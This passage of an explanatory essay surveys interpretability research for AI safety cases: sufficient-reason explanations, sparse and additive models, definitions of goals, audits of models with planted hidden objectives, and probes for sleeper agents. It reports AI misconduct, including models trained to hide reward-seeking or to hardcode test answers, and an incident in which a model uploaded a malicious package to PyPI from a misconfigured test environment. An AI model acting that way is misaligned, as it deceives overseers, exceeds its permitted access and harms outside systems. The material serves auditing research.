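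Critics of the original conjecture doubt that every surprising fact has a reason. One commenter argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary and have no explanation shorter than the check itself. ARC replied that the conjecture concerns a property P so unlikely that chance alone shouldn't produce a single example among all the circuits of a given size. But ARC also says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, and that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are probably too weak to prove it. If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in the sense it needs.

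Even if the conjecture is true, the developer still has to find the advice. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except its outputs. Winer writes that ordinary analysis of model weights scrambled this way would be hopeless in the worst case. This is one reason ARC plans to watch the model during training. A developer who watched training might be able to give an auditor advice that neither could have found in the finished weights. But Winer admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

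### Claims that nobody can write down

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that a mathematician found with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Others can check the counterexample by calculation because the conjecture specifies what a counterexample must do. The claim "This model never deceives its users" has no comparable definition. This is an obstacle for compact proofs as well as for verifiers, because compact proofs can bound only a score that someone can write as a formula.

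If the developer proves a narrower claim instead, such as that a coding agent never sends a file outside the company's network, the auditor has to judge whether that claim is close enough to the real concern. This is still progress, because people can read and dispute a claim much more easily than they can inspect billions of weights. But the proof doesn't cover harms outside the claim, and a model optimized to satisfy the claim may end up causing them.

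Labelled examples can sometimes replace a definition. Arthur needs only a set of inputs that people have sorted into classes, and people can often recognise deception without being able to define it. The guarantee covers the kinds of deception in the examples and depends on the labels being correct.

Detection claims are the easiest to check, because a single example can prove them. An AI system might search for months for a prompt that makes a model lie to its user, but an auditor can read the resulting conversation in minutes. If the problem is too technical to recognise by reading, such as a subtle vulnerability in code, the developer can supply an attack that exploits it.

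ARC has considered an approach that doesn't require defining the harm. Researchers would first explain why a model performs well on ordinary inputs, then flag any new output that looks good for a different reason. For example, a model that had learned to tamper with its own evaluation might get a perfect score through a different mechanism from the one that earned its earlier scores. Winer writes that this approach would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it tries to understand why models perform well.

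## Training networks so that they are easier to explain

A developer who controls training can aim for a network that is easy to explain, instead of searching for explanations afterwards. The developer can train the network to output an explanation with each answer, restrict the network's form so that questions about it are easier to answer, or train its weights so that a verifier finishes quickly.

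### Networks that output their own explanation

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, trained image and text classifiers to name a short sufficient reason for each prediction. Besides the predicted class, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every input feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation S. Each training step has four parts:

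1. Run the network on an input x to get a prediction and a set S.
2. Build a masked input that keeps the features in S and replaces the others.
3. Run the network on the masked input.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card.

L_pred is the ordinary penalty for a wrong answer. L_faith penalises the network if its prediction on the masked input differs from its prediction on x. L_card is the sum of the feature scores, so it favours small sets. Without it, the network could select every feature, which is always sufficient. λ and ξ set the weights of L_faith and L_card.

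The replacement values can be a fixed baseline such as black pixels, random values, or values computed by an attack to change the prediction. The table gives results for the attack version, which changes each pixel by at most 0.12. The other three methods in the table explain networks after ordinary training. Each cell shows the share of the image in the explanation, the share of explanations that survived the attack, and the time per explanation.

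| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network | 1.4%, 99.3%, 10⁻⁶ s | 13.0%, 90.4%, 10⁻⁵ s | 0.5%, 80.9%, 10⁻⁴ s |
| Anchors | 9.0%, 97.5%, 0.1 s | 20.9%, 86.5%, 0.8 s | 20.3%, 88.9%, 119 s |
| SIS | 2.4%, 98.1%, 4.3 s | 0.9%, 84.6%, 195 s | 0.2%, 77.3%, 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.4%, 97.6%, 1.1 s | 60.7%, 92.4%, 15 s | 79.0%, 90.9%, 267 s |

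The self-explaining networks produce explanations far faster, but training them takes at least twice the usual computation. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percent on digits and fell by 1.96 percent on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 percent on ImageNet. On film reviews, where a blank token replaced the words outside the explanation, 98 percent of the explanations were sufficient, compared with 40 percent for Anchors. But they contained 29 percent of the words, while explanations from Anchors contained only 1 percent.

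These measurements don't prove that the explanations are sufficient, because an explanation passes if one attack fails to change the prediction, and a better attack might succeed. In the experiments described earlier, a verifier found most of Anchors' explanations for digits insufficient, even for much smaller changes to the pixels. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason not to present an attack-tested figure as a guarantee in a safety case.

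A developer could get a proof by giving the network's proposed set to a verifier, which takes one call instead of the one per pixel that deletion needs. If the explanation only has to hold for one fixed baseline, a single run of the network can check it. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest such set is still NP-complete, so training helps the network make a good guess but does not solve the general problem.

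A correct explanation may also be uninformative. With random replacement values, the digit network kept about 5 of the 784 pixels, and its prediction stayed the same 99 percent of the time. Five pixels probably could not show a person which digit the image contains. Since the same network selects the pixels and classifies the image from them, it may have learned a private code, like the patches of sea and sky that Merlin could send to Arthur. The loss has no adversary like Morgana to penalise such a code.

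### Networks with a simpler form

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results. It approves an applicant if

β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) ≥ 0,

where β is a constant and each fᵢ is a network with a single input. The worst value of one feature doesn't depend on the others, so the features have a fixed ranking, as in a perceptron. Suppose an applicant's total is 6, and letting each of four features vary could lower it by at most 6, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Fixing the most influential feature is sufficient, because the others can only bring the total down to 0. Deletion might free that feature first, and would then have to keep the other three.

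In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues use this ranking to find a minimum sufficient reason in two stages. First, a verifier bounds the lowest value that each fᵢ can take while its feature varies within the allowed range. Each call to the verifier halves the gap between the bounds, and the calls continue until the ranking is certain. A binary search then finds the shortest list of top-ranked features that is sufficient, using one verifier call on the full model for each test.

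For 1,000 features, the binary search takes about 10 calls, while deletion takes 1,000 and guarantees only a minimal reason. Ranking the features takes another 10,000 calls, or 10 per feature, if each bracket has to shrink by a factor of 1,000. But Bassan and colleagues describe the running time as logarithmic because these calls concern tiny networks and can run in parallel.

On a breast cancer dataset, the method returned 4 features on average in 36 seconds, while deletion in a fixed order returned 16.6 features in 635 seconds. On a dataset of credit applications from FICO, the method was slower than deletion, taking 318 seconds instead of 146, but it returned 5.6 features instead of 15.6. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the search on the FICO data took 7 seconds, but only 25 percent of the explanations were sufficient, because sampling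 can miss a narrow dip between two samples that flips the decision.

The additive form limits what the model can learn. Suppose a review consists of "very" or "not" followed by "good" or "bad". "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. An additive model would have to give the two positive reviews totals of at least zero and the two negative ones totals below zero. That is impossible, because each pair uses the same four words and so has the same combined total. Additive models can work well on tables of medical or financial data, but in language the effect of one word often depends on the others.

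Even this restricted form doesn't make every explanation easy. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that a minimum sufficient reason takes polynomial time to find if each feature has few possible values, because a program can run each fᵢ on all of them. Doing the same for a 64-bit number would take about 1.8 × 10^19 runs. If the features are real numbers, or whole numbers from a huge range, the problem is coNP-hard for neural additive models, and just finding the lowest value of a single fᵢ can be hard.

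Even with short lists, deciding whether a feature is redundant for every input is coNP-complete, for the same subset-sum reason as in the perceptron that awards points to applicants. Bassan and colleagues suggest grouping input values into a few ranges and storing the weights with less precision. Together, these changes also make counting completions feasible. The developer has to make them to the deployed model, since an explanation of a rounded copy could be wrong about the original.

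Combining simple models can also make them harder to explain. A single perceptron is easy to explain, but *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for an ensemble of two perceptrons. Together, the two thresholds can require an exact total, as they could for a perceptron with a detector. With five perceptrons, finding a minimum sufficient reason is as hard as it is for a neural network.

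When a model combines several decision trees, the number of trees affects the difficulty of checking a reason more than their size does. Checking a reason for k trees with m leaves each takes roughly m^k steps, which is a million for three trees with 100 leaves but about 2 × 10^90 for 100 trees with 8 leaves. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones, although each shallow tree is easier to read.

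### Networks that a verifier can handle quickly

A developer can also keep the ordinary form of a network and train it to be easier for a verifier to analyze. A ReLU neuron is *stable* over a region of inputs if it is always on or always off there. The verifier does not need to consider both cases for a stable neuron.

In the lender's network, b = max(0, x2 + x3 − 1). For an applicant with an income but no guarantor, the value inside the brackets ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 if each feature can vary by 0.1, so b is unstable. The neuron max(0, 2·x2 + 2·x3 − 3) gives the same output as b for every yes-or-no input. But with the same variation around this applicant, the value inside its brackets stays between −1.4 and −0.6, so the neuron is always off. Training can favour such weights by penalising every neuron whose lower and upper bounds have opposite signs. Reducing the unstable neurons from 50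 to 10 cuts the possible on–off patterns from about 10^15 to 1,024.

*Certified training* includes the verifier's bounds in the loss. Suppose a network scores an image 5 for the correct class and 3 for a rival class, but over a small region around the image, the bounds are 2 to 8 for the correct class and 1 to 6 for the rival. Ordinary training would count this as correct. Certified training penalises the network as if the scores were 2 and 6, and pushes the ranges apart until the correct class's lower bound is above the rival's upper bound. One pass of bound propagation can then prove the answer for the whole region. The network often loses accuracy on ordinary inputs because it has to satisfy bounds that are wider than the true ranges.

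This kind of training doesn't guarantee that a verifier will finish. Kaulen trained the six image classifiers described earlier with such methods, but α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on some of the tasks.

If a verifier proves that small changes to the pixels cannot alter the answer, the empty set is a sufficient reason within that region, so the explanation is correct but contains no pixels. To learn which pixels matter, the developer has to allow larger changes, which are likely to make more neurons unstable. If every neuron were stable over every possible input, the network would be a single linear formula and could not represent the nonlinear relationships that neural networks are used to learn. Stability can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed to prove claims about small regions, but it helps less with an absence claim.

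### Sparse language models

Work on language models has focused on removing connections or limiting activity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code. After each training step, they set most weights to zero, keeping only the largest in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

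They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other component was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without this restriction) that predicted the training data equally well.

One circuit determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and 9 connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit, for nested lists, averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the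 model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's score on its own task, because it revealed a failure on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

However, sparse weights don't remove the worst-case difficulty. Each pair neuron in the party network has only two incoming connections, and finding a small circuit there is still NP-hard. Gao and colleagues used gradient descent to choose which nodes to keep, which didn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit, and then removed some unnecessary nodes by hand. Each of the three circuits they interpreted in detail took a researcher about a day.

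Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off single weights, had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, and tested the rules on new text. The rules held up for only 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models. Sparsity still made a clear difference. In a second pair of models, the figures were 9.6 percent for the sparse model and 1.5 percent for its dense counterpart.

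*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits activations instead of weights. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer but lets only 8 be active for each token. For 14 of the 15 prompts tested, a circuit of at most 50 neurons retained 95 percent of the probability of the model's answer, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. In another example, an 11-neuron circuit was enough to predict the word "eat", but deleting it from the model left a fifth of the original probability. Other neurons could therefore produce part of the behaviour without it, so deleting a circuit may not fully disable a dangerous behaviour.

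Training can make a network look clearer than it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an older method that used an activation function to make neurons compete, so that a few strong ones suppressed the rest. More neurons then seemed to stand for a single concept. But the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of concepts at low strength, and a later step in the network could amplify these weak signals. An auditor who read only the strong activations would have missed this information.

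### Whether developers would accept the cost

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, suggests that models designed to be interpretable may be a more practical route to auditable AI if the design doesn't substantially reduce capability. Weight-sparse models don't yet meet that condition. Gao and colleagues estimate that theirs need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. They also found it hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

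Other kinds of sparsity add much less to a model's size or loss. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same performance, though they tested this only on small models. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models to use fewer attention links between tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters kept 0.44 percent of its links, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Some circuits had 100 times fewer connections between components. But the method doesn't simplify what happens inside the other layers, so it also provides less understanding of the model.

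A developer might make a model interpretable only where it matters most. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, as an alternative to finding more efficient ways to train sparse ones. Gao and colleagues took a first step by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one. When they translated this change to the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a test on a different task. They suggest training a bridged model only on an important area, such as deception or refusal, and using it as a tool for safety cases.

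This answers much of the objection about cost, but the safety case would then depend on how well the sparse model matches the dense one. A sparse model trained on known examples of deception cannot learn a mechanism that only an unseen trigger activates. A bridged model could help find a defect or explain a known behaviour, but finding nothing suspicious in it would be weak evidence that the dense model is safe.

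Another option is to let a small interpretable model make the critical decision. For example, an additive model could decide whether a coding agent may send a file, using a few recorded facts such as the file's type and destination. The developer could then prove claims about the additive model without explaining the agent, provided that the agent has no other way to send files. This works only for decisions that a simple model can make well. Judging whether a long answer deceives its reader takes much more ability, and even the sparse models that Gao and colleagues hope to build would only match GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

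## Whether the results reach questions about a model's goals

Judging whether a model deceives people often requires judging what it is trying to achieve. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gave the standard account of how a model could have hidden goals. It considers a trained model that is itself an optimiser, with an objective that may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Such a model could be *deceptively aligned*, pursuing the developers' objective only as a means to its own. The hardness theorems are about features, neurons and outputs, so they apply to hidden goals only if someone can describe those goals in the same terms.

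### What a theorem about goals would need

A hardness theorem needs an exactly defined question, a specified set of inputs, and a reduction from a known hard problem. The main obstacle for questions about goals is the definition. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a proposal by MacDermott and colleagues that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimising for that goal. Under this definition, a mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese in a maze is more directed towards the cheese than a mouse that wanders at random.

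To turn this into a computational question, suppose a ReLU network chooses between two actions on each input, its features are all yes-or-no, and a goal is a quickly computed score for each action. The difficulty then depends on the details:

| Possible meaning of "the model pursues a goal" | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| All its choices maximise some score or other | Trivial, because the answer is always yes |
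| Its choices on 1,000 listed inputs maximise a given score | Polynomial time |
| Its choices on every input maximise a given score | coNP-complete |
| It takes a forbidden action on at least one input | NP-complete |

The answer to the first question is always yes, because a score can give a point for whatever the model does. The two hard cases follow from the network that computes a 3-SAT formula. If output 1 is the forbidden action, the network takes it on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If output 0 always scores higher, the network maximises the score on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

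None of these definitions captures what people mean by a hidden goal, since a network that takes a forbidden action on one strange input may just have a bug. The same problem applies to published results that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites as limits on verifying alignment. One, by Agarwal, shows that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple networks and undecidable (no program can answer correctly in every case) for systems as powerful as a general-purpose computer. These theorems would cover goals only if a goal could be defined as such a property.

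Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively under any definition. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to look for cheese as any other, so its behaviour can't show whether it wants cheese. It is also unclear how finely to specify a goal. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a language model that blocks an administrator's access to its weights might be protecting the weights or resisting all outside intervention. With two mice, each one's best move can depend on what the other will do, and the standard way of calculating the best moves takes exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows.

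*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids some of these problems by measuring only how fully a model pursues a task it has been given. The measure is

GD = (actual result − baseline result) / (best result its capabilities allow − baseline result),

where the baseline makes no use of the model's capabilities. If the baseline builds a tower of 2 blocks, the model could build one of 10 and it actually builds one of 8, GD is 0.75. An auditor can calculate this only for a known task, so it can't reveal an unknown goal.

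Without an agreed definition, nobody has proved that finding hidden goals is hard, and nobody has proved that it is easy.

### Harder than explanation, or easier

To show that questions about a model's goals are at least as hard as questions about its circuits, someone would have to translate a circuit problem into a question about goals. One argument is that finding a goal means understanding the circuits that implement it, but this translates in the wrong direction. If a full account of a model's circuits would reveal its goals, then a fast method for finding circuits would also be a fast method for finding goals, so goals would be no harder than circuits. Another argument is that a goal can affect behaviour in any situation, which is a good reason to think that showing a model lacks a particular goal is at least as hard.

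The closest thing to such a proof may be a theorem in Haralambiev (2026), *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. It shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, the trigger for a model's bad behaviour can be scrambled so well that no efficient method predicts which inputs will activate it any better than guessing. Haralambiev extends this to probes that read activations. This extension is doubtful, because a network that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe might be able to read the result.

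The opposite view is that a goal may leave a simple trace. In the 3-SAT network, it is hard to find an input that activates the neuron computing the formula, but easy to check whether a given input does. Monitoring a model for a hidden goal could similarly be much easier than explaining the model or predicting when it will act on the goal.

Haralambiev summarises evidence for this view. Simple probes detected "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors, with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive case higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Other researchers detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. But these probes may depend on a conflict between the model's behaviour and what it represents as true or acceptable. A model that represents its harmful behaviour as helpful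 may show no such conflict, so a low probe score is weak evidence that the model has no harmful goal.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

The most direct evidence comes from audits of models whose hidden objectives the researchers already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward in unintended ways and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This shows that auditors can find a hidden objective without a formal definition of a goal or a complete explanation of the network, although the experiment tested only one model.

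Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 14 hidden behaviours, each in two ways, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from revealing them. Some of the behaviours resemble goals, such as secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or trying to make users emotionally attached, while others, such as flattery, are more like habits.

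An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58 percent without access to the audited model's internals.

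Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. One difficulty, which a faster way to find circuits would not have fixed, was turning clues into the right hypothesis. In one case, a model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

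In another case, access to a model's internals clearly helped. With chat alone, the agent found the model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. With either of two tools that used only prompts, it succeeded in 15.

As in the red-team exercise Amodei described, every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark did not test whether an audit could correctly clear a model. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent. At that rate, even with no false alarms, a clean result would lower an estimated 10 percent chance of a hidden goal only to about 8 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones.

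### Looking inside a model after an incident

When a model misbehaves outside an experiment, researchers have no known answer against which to check their explanations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the test environments were misconfigured and gave them access. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

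In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet it had reached as simulated. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake or whether the model's internal state contradicted what it wrote. One tool Anthropic used was a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. An NLA has one part that describes an activation in words and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

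For 234 of its actions, Mythos 5's reasoning included an explicit statement that the environment was simulated. For 44 of these, or 19 percent, the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool compared activations with those that typically come before a given word. It detected signs of uncertainty at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, versus 8.2 percent in a control sample.

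The investigators also asked the model follow-up questions. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the NLA repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing a justification for continuing, so the descriptions may reflect only that text rather than a hidden motive. Anthropic considers the evidence from internals weakly suggestive and trusts the model's written reasoning and answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

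Experiments on behaviour were more informative. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence from the incident one piece at a time judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not significantly change what it did. It abandoned its original plan to upload the package only when a message made it unambiguous that the target was on the public internet.

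Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned tasks. That finding is useful evidence about these incidents, but it doesn't prove the models have no such goals. Anthropic's audits before release had also failed to reveal misalignment this severe.

Another reason for caution about NLAs is that a monitoring model may miss false details in their descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitoring model could pick out the true description of an activation. The model chose it over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, the model chose correctly only 56 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.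 An NLA's training rewards descriptions that distinguish one activation from another, but those descriptions may still contain false details.

A single detail can change the conclusion about a model's goals. In one case, an NLA described a model's clean-up after an exploit as an attempt to avoid detection. If that claim were false, the model might just have been tidying up.

### When several explanations fit

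Better tools and unlimited computing power might still not identify a model's goal. A model that answers questions well might be aiming for correct answers, or for whatever answers its grader rewards. Both goals predict the same answers whenever the grader is right, so analysing those answers can't tell the goals apart. The same problem can arise when researchers look inside the network.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the "exclusive or", x1 ⊕ x2. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps, for example:

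- (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2)
- (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x2 AND NOT x1)

The researchers found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They averaged about 536 valid interpretations each as combinations of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. Even one neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.2 as "true", but AND if we count only those above 0.7.

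Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms and looked for each in the network. They found perfect matches for both, in a total of 159 places. A match had to pass a causal test, in which changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. In a further experiment, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five increased the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

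This is a different problem from computational hardness. The search was feasible and found every circuit, but the criteria did not determine which explanation was correct. Choosing the smallest circuit did not give a unique answer either.

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. Nanda's emphasis on measurable tasks fits this view. An auditor who can predict a model's next act of sabotage has learned something useful, even if another explanation would have predicted it equally well. Those who want a unique explanation could adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

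Another reply is that different circuits may be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the researchers varied how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections but seemed to perform the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The method did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two distinct rules.

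*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reported a less reassuring result for GPT-2 small, an early language model. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable components and how to measure success, using only settings from published work. Fixed rules then turned each resulting circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. This produced statements for 7,561 combinations of settings, and two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the second most common to its late layers. The circuits' behaviour was also almost uncorrelated, so they were not just different versions of one mechanism.

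These results are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the method of finding circuits largely the same, while Mahale deliberately changed it. Mahale's study covers only one model and one task, but it suggests that two competent auditors could submit contradictory explanations without either making a mistake.

Claims about small groups of neurons can also be ambiguous. In the Goodfire essay on readable neurons, removing 18 neurons made a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar experiments on three smaller models, testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 chosen neurons for each question. The full group changed the model's preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Such pairs were more common when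 the model was less confident of its original answer.

Yavuz also found that neurons can be important without containing the information an auditor is looking for. When a model answered questions about capital cities, switching off 12 neurons reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The model's answers depended on these neurons, but the neurons did not seem to contain anything specific to the question. Similarly, switching off some neurons might stop a model from deceiving people even if those neurons don't represent a goal of deceiving people.

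An auditor can sometimes tell rival explanations apart by finding an input on which they make different predictions. For the model that answers questions, the auditor could use questions that the grader is known to mark incorrectly. If the model gives the wrong answers that the grader marks as correct, it is probably not just aiming to be correct. The auditor has to think of the rival goal before designing such a test.
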